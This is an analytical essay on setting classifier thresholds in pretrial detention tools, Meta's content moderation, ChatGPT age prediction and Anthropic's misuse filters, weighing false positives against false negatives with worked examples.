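The Court could avoid the question because Salerno had challenged the Act as a whole. To uphold it, the Court only had to find that the procedures were adequate for some defendants. Rehnquist pointed to the defendant's rights to a lawyer, to testify and to cross-examine witnesses, and to the judge's duty to give written reasons. Defendants don't always get all these protections at the first bail decision. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied four Utah counties where judges made that decision from a paper file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer.

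Rehnquist also held that this kind of detention is regulation, not punishment. That matters for the threshold because Walen's case for a high criminal standard depends on keeping crime prevention out of the decision to punish. If detention isn't punishment, preventing crime can be the whole reason for it. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the majority had just changed the label. By the same reasoning, he wrote, Congress could impose a night-time curfew on everyone without a job, since that would also be meant to prevent crime rather than to punish.

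### How much crime would justify a month in jail?

In *Salerno*, the Supreme Court said that the public's interest in safety can "outweigh" a person's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, try to weigh the two. They ask what the law's approach would require if courts followed it, but they don't endorse that approach.

In their online survey, respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, for example, spending a month in jail and being burgled. If someone chose the month in jail, the next question offered a longer stay, perhaps a year. After a few such choices, respondents said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The questions were always about the respondents themselves because, as Stevenson explains in the podcast, people asked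 about a stranger called George might assume that he had done something to deserve jail.

The middle answers give a threshold for each crime. If a robbery is as bad as three days in jail, jailing someone for a day is worthwhile only if it has at least a one-in-three chance of preventing one.

| Crime | Equally bad time in jail (median answer) | Chance of preventing the crime that would justify one day in jail |
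|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 100% |
| Robbery | 3 days | 33% |
| Serious assault | 1 month | about 3% |

Longer detention does more harm to the detainee, so a court needs a higher chance of preventing a serious assault to justify it. That chance would be about 50% for two weeks in jail and near certainty for a month. But in a 2010 study of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, only 2.5% of the highest-risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a month. Courts would have to jail 40 of these people for a month to prevent one violent offence, so by the median answer they would do 40 times as much harm as they prevented.

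In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson report that nearly a third of respondents had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and that their median answers were almost the same as everyone else's. The conclusion also holds if offences that don't lead to arrest are counted. If one violent offence in five led to an arrest, the monthly risk in the top group would be 12.5%, and courts would still have to jail eight people to prevent one offence.

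The survey is less persuasive about the gravest crimes, because murder and rape weren't among the three it covered. Suppose a man has a 2% chance of killing his former partner within a month. Jailing 50 such men for a month would take away a total of about four years of liberty and save a life, which many people would accept. A danger to one particular person is also much closer to Rehnquist's "identified and articulable threat" than a high risk score is. The survey results are therefore a strong argument against jailing people because they belong to a high-risk group, but a weaker one against jailing someone who has threatened a particular person.

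A defender of current practice could also argue that arrested people deserve less concern than victims because many of them are guilty. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts already discount detainees' welfare in this way. They find this very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, though they admit that giving equal weight to an arrested person and someone that person has credibly threatened can seem unjust. They want legislatures to state what probability of what harm, over what period, is enough to justify detention.

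### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about these tools began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica studied the scores, from 1 to 10, that COMPAS gave defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) summarises the findings. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as white people to be labelled low-risk.

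Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups because about the same share of Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV).

Both were right. Chouldechova showed that both findings can follow from a difference in base rates. In her data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended and 39% of white defendants did. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the share of true cases that the tool misses. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of all defendants. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives

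FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and only the groups' base rates differ.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of them) | 325 | 260 |
| All people flagged (60% correctly) | 542 | 433 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
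| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are much more likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. If a flag adds 30 days in jail, people in the first group who won't reoffend will spend about four more days there on average than their counterparts in the second. In facial recognition, by contrast, the National Physical Laboratory found unequal false match rates that base rates couldn't explain.

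Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off for high risk, any score above 4, was too low, and preferred 7. Chouldechova found that the error rates were still unequal at 7. She also thought a cut-off that high conflicted with the values of the people who use such tools, who treat a false negative as 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. The expected-cost rule converts those ratios to thresholds of 28% and about 6%. Stevenson and Mayson's respondents would require near certainty that a person would commit a serious assault before jailing them for a month. These figures don't all concern the same decision or the same crimes, but the gap between them is far too large for better data to close.

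### One threshold or equal error rates

If PPV and error rates can't both be equal across races, a court has to decide which matters more. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, defend a single threshold for everyone. They define c as the number of violent crimes that detaining one person must prevent, on average, to be justified. If society would detain up to four people to prevent one violent crime, c is 0.25, and the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is above 25%. Equalising the false positive rates would require a different threshold for each race. A court might then detain white defendants who scored above 4 but Black defendants only if they scored above 6.

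They tested this on 3,377 Broward County defendants, using their own risk model and assuming that the court detained 30% of them. With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who committed no violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. Equalising those last two rates while detaining the same number of people would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of those detained would be people whom the single threshold would have released.

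That is a real cost, but a single threshold also has a moral argument in its favour, because it treats two people who pose the same danger the same way. False positive rates can also mislead. If police arrested many more harmless Black people for trivial offences and judges released them all, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, though nobody would be better off.

On the other side, the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that comparing errors is a better guide to fairness than comparing predictive value. Predictive value bears on what a court should believe about a defendant, she reasoned, but fairness depends on what the court does to them. A harmless defendant who is jailed is no better off because the label is equally reliable for other races.

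The case for one threshold also assumes that the score measures danger equally well for everyone. Scores predict arrests, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score don't pose the same danger. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves show that a single threshold can hide deliberate discrimination. In their example, 20% of each race reoffends and the threshold for detention is 30%. A malicious official sorts Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. Only Black defendants are then jailed, even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone.

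A single threshold is the better rule when the scores are equally informative for both groups, and unequal error rates are a good reason to check whether the scores are. But both sides took the detention rate as given. Corbett-Davies and colleagues fixed it at 30% because COMPAS rated that share of defendants as medium or high risk. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce the number of harmless people in jail in both groups, and if courts used a threshold close to Stevenson and Mayson's, few people of any race would be jailed because of a score.

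### What judges do with the scores now

Recent evidence suggests that the tools change fewer decisions than their supporters or critics expected. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and finds that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which a pretrial tool's recommendations didn't make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with an algorithm made them less accurate.

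In Imai and colleagues' Utah trial, which has data on 9,855 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw a defendant's PSA results. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges who couldn't see the recommendation released the defendant on those terms only about 20% of the time, compared with about 28% for judges who could. The tool made judges somewhat more lenient, but they still jailed or required bail from most of the people it recommended releasing.

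The effective threshold in Utah was therefore much stricter on defendants than the one in the matrix. The matrix itself may be too strict for some jurisdictions. An earlier trial, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggested that the PSA's recommendations are needlessly severe unless a jurisdiction considers missed court dates and new crimes sufficiently harmful.

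A validation study in Fulton County, Georgia, summarised by Advancing Pretrial, found that nearly 40% of people held in jail until their cases ended had risk scores of only 1 or 2 for missing court. About 10% of the people judges released had scores of 5 or 6.

In New Jersey, judges can detain someone only if the prosecutor asks them to. They detained 19.9% of eligible defendants in the first half of 2025 and put 68% on some level of monitoring, according to preliminary figures from the New Jersey Judiciary. The cut-offs between levels of monitoring therefore affect more people than the cut-off for jail. Even an automatic recommendation of no release often doesn't lead to detention. In the year to June 2025, 146 gun charges carried this recommendation and made the defendant eligible for detention. Only 74 of them involved a defendant whom a judge detained.

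Imai and colleagues raise a problem that no threshold on these scores can solve. A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but not how much bail or jail would change the outcome. Suppose that 60 out of 100 high-scoring defendants would be arrested again after release without bail, and 55 after paying bail. Requiring bail from all 100 would prevent five arrests. Among 100 lower-scoring defendants, bail might cut the number of arrests from 30 to 15. A court that ranks people by risk would demand bail from the first group, although demanding it from the second would prevent three times as many arrests.

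## Meta: how sure a filter must be before it removes a post

When a filter scores a post on Facebook or Instagram, both owned by Meta, software often acts on the score automatically. The threshold therefore has more influence on the outcome than it does in a courtroom, where a judge can ignore a risk score, or in a screening clinic. A false positive is a post that Meta removes or hides although it breaks no rule, and a false negative is a threat, an insult or a gory video that breaks the rules but stays up.

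### From a score to a deletion

People post billions of items a day on the two platforms, and software makes most of the removals, often before anyone has seen the post, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023). Meta (2022) says that an AI model first predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, says in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that besides the probability of a violation, classifiers score how severe it would be and how fast the post is spreading.

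Each action needs its own threshold. The threshold for sending a post to a reviewer can be low, because reviewing a harmless post does little harm. The threshold for deletion should be much higher, because deleting a post silences its author. The Oversight Board complains that Meta demotes posts without explanation, which makes mistakes hard to contest, so demotion may be a less mild compromise than it looks.

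Reporting a post doesn't guarantee that a person will look at it. Meta says its technology decides some user reports automatically.

### October 2023: from 80% to 40% to 25%

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner and colleagues, 2023), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, describes how Meta responded. According to a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Warren, the company normally hid a comment only if its system was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules, but it halved that threshold across much of the Middle East and soon lowered it again for the Palestinian territories alone.

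If the scores are accurate probabilities, the expected-cost rule shows what values would justify each setting:

| Where | Threshold for hiding a comment | Values that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | 80% | Hiding a harmless comment is 4 times as bad as leaving up a hateful one |
| Much of the Middle East | 40% | Leaving up a hateful comment is 1.5 times as bad as hiding a harmless one |
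| Palestinian territories | 25% | Leaving up a hateful comment is 3 times as bad as hiding a harmless one |

Lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% hides between 1.5 and 3 extra harmless comments for each extra hateful one. That may be reasonable in a week of massacres and bombing, because incitement can get people killed, while hiding a comment does only a small harm to its author.

It is harder to justify a separate setting for Palestinians. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that a Meta spokesperson told the *Journal* that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so Meta had to lower the threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. But a calibrated score already takes a higher base rate into account. If more comments break the rules, more will score above 40%, and the filter will hide more of them without a change in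 the threshold. Meta was trying to keep the amount of visible hateful material equal across regions, but it did so by treating commenters unequally, since a comment that scored 30% would be hidden if it came from Gaza but not if it came from Lebanon.

Meta could have given a better reason for lowering the threshold. If the model was trained in quieter times, its scores may have been too low during the surge, so a score of 25% might have corresponded to a true probability of 40%. However, Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic. A classifier that handles a dialect poorly will also give some harmless comments high scores, and a lower threshold hides more of them. Meta could have checked which problem was bigger by having speakers of the dialect read a sample of the comments that scored between 25% and 40%.

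In Hebrew, by contrast, Meta admitted internally that it hadn't been using its classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the system to work properly, according to a passage from the *Journal* quoted by The Intercept (2023). Lowering that classifier's threshold would therefore have had no effect. Meta has publicly pledged to apply its rules equally around the world, but one employee wrote in an internal forum for Muslim staff that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

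Outside critics collected examples of wrongful removals. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter cites more than 200 cases of alleged censorship that the Palestinian group 7amleh recorded in three weeks, as well as comments that Instagram hid because they contained Palestinian flag emojis. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases from over 60 countries, but said they weren't necessarily representative. Collections like these prove that false positives happened, but not how common they were or how many hateful comments the lower threshold caught.

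### When software also decides the appeal

Meta lowered its thresholds for deleting posts as well as for hiding comments. The Oversight Board says this applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, under four policies: graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The Board does not give percentages.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), one of its first cases from the Gaza war, concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Without any human review, Meta's software removed the video as graphic violence and then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers showed "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. After the Board took the case, Meta said it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rule banned. It said the post should have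 stayed up behind a warning screen either way, because the user was raising awareness.

The Board thought the lower threshold may have made this mistake more likely. But if the classifiers were highly confident, the normal threshold might have removed the video too. The classifiers assessed how gory the video was, while the exception depended on why somebody had posted it, so running the same classifiers again on appeal could not correct the mistake. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed as hate speech. Most of them used a new option to explain the context, and of those, a fifth said they were raising awareness and a third said they were joking.

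Meta tried to make its mistakes less harmful. It didn't add the usual "strike" to a user's account when its software deleted a copy of a video that staff had already judged to break the rules. Enough strikes can lead to a suspension. By the expected-cost rule, less harmful false positives justify a lower threshold. The Board agreed that withholding strikes helped, and accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions. But it held that safety concerns don't justify erring towards removal when people are documenting possible war crimes, since outsiders may have no other way to learn of them. Meta's temporary thresholds were still in force on 11 December, more than two months after the attack.

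### January 2025: "much higher confidence"

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change in the other direction. In a video transcribed by Tech Policy Press, he said that filters were taking down too many harmless posts and that Meta would make them require "much higher confidence" before removing anything. He acknowledged that Meta would catch less of the harmful material as a result.

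Meta also stopped scanning for less serious violations and now waits for somebody to report them. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggests that this may be the most important change. A post with one of those violations stays up if nobody reports it, no matter how high it would have scored. Meta still hides bullying and some other harmful posts from teenagers without waiting for a report, so in effect it treats missing a harmful post as worse when a teenager would see it.

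Free-speech groups welcomed the announcement. The American group FIRE said the changes closely matched its own recommendations and would reduce false positives. *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* (Inserra, 2025) praised the effort to make fewer mistakes. The digital rights group EFF (2025) was glad that Meta had admitted the faults of automated moderation, and cited reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would relax its restrictions for everyone, not only on heated topics in American politics.

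Critics feared for the people targeted by abusive posts. OpenGlobalRights published an article calling the changes "a serious threat to human rights". In April 2025, the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* said that Meta had announced them "hastily" and hadn't disclosed whether it had first studied their effect on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would do more damage in some countries, especially those at war, than in others.

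The same minorities can suffer from both errors, so it isn't obvious which threshold protects them. In cases it decided that April, the Board found that Meta had wrongly removed a drag artist's video and wrongly left up three posts calling for violence against Muslims and immigrants during the 2024 riots in Britain. The Board said that Meta had been too slow to bring in crisis measures during those riots, so it doesn't object to stricter moderation in an emergency, provided that people check the results.

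### Fewer mistakes, or just fewer removals?

Before the change, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it then halved its mistakes in the United States in one quarter, partly by raising thresholds and partly by switching off its least accurate systems. By August, it had cut them by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

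Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the 50% cut, and reports that Meta was removing much less. Facebook took action on 3.4 million items of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. As Social Media Today observes, a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer mistakes. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If Meta switched it off for half of its users, mistakes would fall to 75, but correct removals would also fall from 850 to 425, and the filter would be no more accurate.

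In December 2025, Meta began publishing a better measure, the positive predictive value of its removals, which it calls precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. Removals seem to have become somewhat more reliable since the earlier estimate of one or two mistakes in ten, though Meta may have calculated the two figures differently.

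Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That rate is far lower than one removal in ten only because the total includes hundreds of billions of posts that no filter was likely to touch. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale reports Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025, which include more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together, that is about 570,000 a day.

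### What happened to violent posts and bullying

Precision doesn't count the rule-breaking posts a filter misses, so a filter that removed only the most blatant posts would score close to 100%. Meta tracks misses with prevalence, an estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the figures for late 2025.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
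|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was reducing mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

The figure has roughly tripled since the announcement. Meta attributed an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to "changes we made to reduce mistakes", so the threshold probably caused some of the rise. It is unclear how much, since wars and changes in labelling also affected the figures.

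Bullying on Facebook rose much less, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter, and Meta again mainly blamed labelling. But this measure leaves out a lot of bullying, because Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that it counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. It excludes a joke that only classmates would recognise as cruel, which is also the kind of post that a filter is most likely to miss.

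These figures aren't enough to calculate the implied trade-off, which is the number of wrongful removals Meta avoids for each extra violation it leaves up. Meta counts mistaken removals in posts but missed violations in views, and one violent video can have ten views or ten million. The precision isn't enough to work out the threshold either, because it is an average over both blatant and borderline posts.

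### Marking its own work

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removed posts according to Meta's own rules. Two reviewers may check a post, with a third to settle disagreements. This is a sensible way to check whether Meta follows its rules, but it can't show whether the rules are good. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people. A post that the new policy allows no longer counts as a miss, even if it hurts the people it is about.

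Meta publishes precision only as a worldwide figure for each platform. The 2023 dispute was about one dialect in a small region, where precision could have fallen sharply without visibly changing the global average. The Board has asked for the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that people later reversed, which would be more useful.

Comparisons over time are also becoming harder. Meta said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and count the ones that were missed, they may miss the same posts. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) records that EY, an accounting firm, checked some of Meta's figures once, for the last quarter of 2021. EY checked whether Meta had followed its own criteria, before the precision measure existed.

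### Why one change leaked and Meta announced the other

Meta disclosed part of the 2023 change. Reuters' *Meta says it’s stepping up misinformation enforcement during Israel-Hamas war* (2023) reported on 18 October that Meta had lowered the threshold at which it stops promoting borderline posts, and BNN Bloomberg reported that it was making potentially offensive comments less visible. The leak revealed the percentages and the separate setting for Palestinians.

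Meta had obvious reasons to announce the 2025 change and keep quiet about the details of the 2023 one. The 2025 change let it promise everyone less censorship, and the people who would see more abuse as a result couldn't yet point to any particular post. The 2023 change singled out one population, which was hard to reconcile with a promise of equal treatment. Companies tend to publicise a threshold when its benefits are easier to see than its harms, so voluntary announcements are a poor guide to which thresholds need scrutiny.

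Even the public announcement contained no number. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2025) complained that Meta gave no examples of posts it would now allow, so the change could mean anything from a transformed platform to no difference. Nobody outside Meta knows whether 80% is still the normal threshold for hiding comments, or what the threshold for deleting posts has ever been. Secrecy might make the filters a little harder for spammers to get around, but spammers can already test the filters by posting variations and seeing which survive. Knowing the threshold would help them very little because they can't see the scores.

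Meta is now replacing many of its filters with more advanced AI. In an early test, the AI found more than twice as many posts soliciting sex as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Someone still has to decide how much of the improvement should go towards catching more abuse and how much towards sparing harmless posts. Meta says each model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks" before use, but doesn't say what they are. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urge Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and in conflict zones.

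## AI chat assistants: age prediction and misuse filters

Companies that run chat assistants use classifiers to decide what each user may do. OpenAI restricts some kinds of conversation for ChatGPT users it estimates are under 18. Anthropic's filters stop its most capable Claude models from answering requests that might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Both companies say they would rather restrict some people wrongly than fail to detect a minor or a terrorist.

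### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists some of the signals the model uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the person talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user entered. It can also change, so an adult may lose the adult version after using it for months.

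A false positive here is an adult whom ChatGPT treats as a teenager, and a false negative is a teenager whom it treats as an adult. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it will "default to an U18 experience". By the expected-cost rule, this makes sense if missing a teenager is worse than misjudging an adult. How much worse OpenAI takes it to be depends on what it means by "confident". If it wants to be 90% sure that a user is an adult, it treats a missed teenager as nine times as bad as a misjudged adult. If 60% is enough, the ratio is only 1.5.

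### What a misjudged adult loses, and how to appeal

Since August 2026, users whom the system classifies as teenagers have received a separate version of ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It restricts graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play, among other things. It may also steer someone who seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment towards guided study. An adult misclassified as a teenager can still use it for most purposes, but a crime novelist or a university student might find it irritating. The teen version carries no advertising, so OpenAI may also lose some revenue for each adult it misclassifies.

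When a new prediction moves someone into the teen version, OpenAI emails them and shows a prompt to verify their age. A company called Persona checks their age using a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes the selfies and IDs within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it. Adults moved by an updated prediction can verify at any time, but others have to check whether their account offers the option.

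An easy appeal makes false positives less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold for teen mode. But some adults won't give a company their face or passport, so for them being misjudged as a teen may be permanent. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that having to hand over more personal information to correct the mistake bothered many misjudged adults more than the extra click. Biometric Update complained that OpenAI called the process "fast" and "simple" without plainly labelling it as biometrics or age verification.

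The selfie check is a second age estimate, based on the user's face, so adults who look young are probably more likely to fail it and need to show an ID.

### Privacy against child safety

OpenAI promised in January to track the rollout closely, but neither its help page nor its August announcement gives an error rate for age prediction. The announcement does mention new tests of how OpenAI's models treat under-18s on subjects such as self-harm. Those tests assume the user is already known to be a teenager, so they can't show how often ChatGPT fails to recognise one.

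The only error rate to emerge for OpenAI's age-prediction system came from the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026. The *Journal* found that the system had at times taken about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million minors taken for adults. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The figure may be out of date, and it doesn't show how many adults the system took for minors.

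The *Journal* was investigating OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic chats. OpenAI's own advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they thought minors would get access, and in March OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. One age threshold may not be enough, because mistaking a 15-year-old for an adult does more harm if it lets them have erotic chats than if it only lets them read gorier fiction. OpenAI could keep one threshold for ordinary use and require much stronger evidence of age for erotica.

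The privacy objection to age prediction is that OpenAI analyses everyone's habits and conversation topics to find the minors. Asking every user for ID instead would collect far more sensitive data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system flags 88 of them along with 10% of the adults. Then 90 adults have to choose between showing their face or ID and staying in teen mode. If OpenAI checked everybody, all 900 adults would have to choose. Lowering the threshold to catch more teenagers would raise the number of adults facing that choice from 90 towards 900.

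The child-safety case depends on how well the teen version protects its users. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. One tester posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes, but ChatGPT didn't alert the parent. Other testers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for an hour without triggering an alert. Some other protections worked.

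These failures weaken the argument for a low threshold. If the teen version does little to protect a suicidal 13-year-old, moving more users into it helps little, however accurate the age prediction is. Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company fixes the problems. That would prevent more harm for each teenager the classifier identified, but an adult misjudged as a teenager would lose the whole service until they verified their age.

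Appeals also correct only the error of putting adults in teen mode, because teenagers who get the adult version usually have a reason to keep quiet. If OpenAI relied on complaints to adjust its threshold, it would tend to let more and more teenagers through.

### Filters that block biology and hacking

Anthropic's misuse filters are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and Claude's answers. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, which could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately sets its filters to catch requests it knows are likely to be harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

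For biology, Anthropic went further and blocked almost everything. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that many legitimate projects look dangerous. Researchers developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating components of snake venom. Refining the filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, so Anthropic was also weighing the refusals against the delay for people who had no interest in biology.

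When the filter blocks a request, a less capable Claude model normally answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. A false positive therefore does less harm than it would if the user got no answer.

### How often the filters block harmless requests

Anthropic has published several figures, but they measure different things.

| Date | System | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
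| 2025 | First "Constitutional Classifiers" | About 0.38% more of ordinary traffic refused |
| January 2026 | Second version | 0.05% of ordinary traffic refused |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 at launch | Filters trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 after an update | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but filters still likelier to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model |

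Anthropic said that the increase in refusals in 2025 wasn't statistically significant. The January figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers. That figure counts all refusals, including correct ones, but if dangerous requests are very rare, it is almost the same as the false positive rate.

*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June figure, which looks a hundred times worse than January's. Much of that difference could come from counting sessions instead of requests. If a filter had a 0.05% chance of blocking each request independently, it would trigger in about 1% of 20-request sessions. The Fable 5 filters also cover more subjects, including hacking and some kinds of AI development. They were probably stricter, as Anthropic intended, but by much less than a factor of a hundred.

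An average over all users also doesn't show the effect on specialists. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5 passed about 8% of its tasks to a weaker model, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. Users should now see far fewer blocks on lab results, symptoms and school biology. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests, but gives no figure. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from better discrimination and how much from accepting more misses.

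The filters for hacking got stricter after launch. In June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 because of concerns about its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic worked with the government on another filter, which the company admits flags harmless coding and debugging more often, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. In its September system card, a published report on a model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

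### Five hundred refusals for one dangerous request

Suppose that one request in a million is dangerous, and that a filter blocks every dangerous request and 0.05% of the harmless ones. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, because nobody outside the companies knows how rare dangerous requests are. In a million requests, the filter will stop one dangerous user and refuse about 500 harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of the people it refuses are dangerous. Convicting people in court on that basis would be deeply unjust, but a refusal delays most people by only a few minutes.

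Whether 500 refusals are worth it depends on how likely the dangerous request was to lead to a disaster. Suppose each refusal wastes five minutes, for a total of about 42 hours, and an attack would kill 1,000 people who each had 40 years left to live. If answering the request had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, blocking it saves an expected 350 hours of life, which easily justifies the refusals. If the chance was one in ten million, blocking it saves an expected 35 hours, so the refusals aren't quite justified.

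These numbers are also invented, but they show that the size of the catastrophe can't settle the question alone, because it has to be multiplied by a tiny probability that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

As in breast screening, the average can hide how little a stricter setting adds. Suppose the filter catches 90% of dangerous requests and blocks 0.05% of harmless ones, while a stricter setting would catch 95% but block 1%. In a million requests, the stricter setting would add 9,500 refusals and stop 0.05 more dangerous requests, or 190,000 extra refusals for each additional dangerous request stopped. If each refusal wastes five minutes, that adds up to almost 16,000 hours. If stopping that one request had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an attack, the stricter setting would be worthwhile only if the attack would kill more than about 45,000 people.

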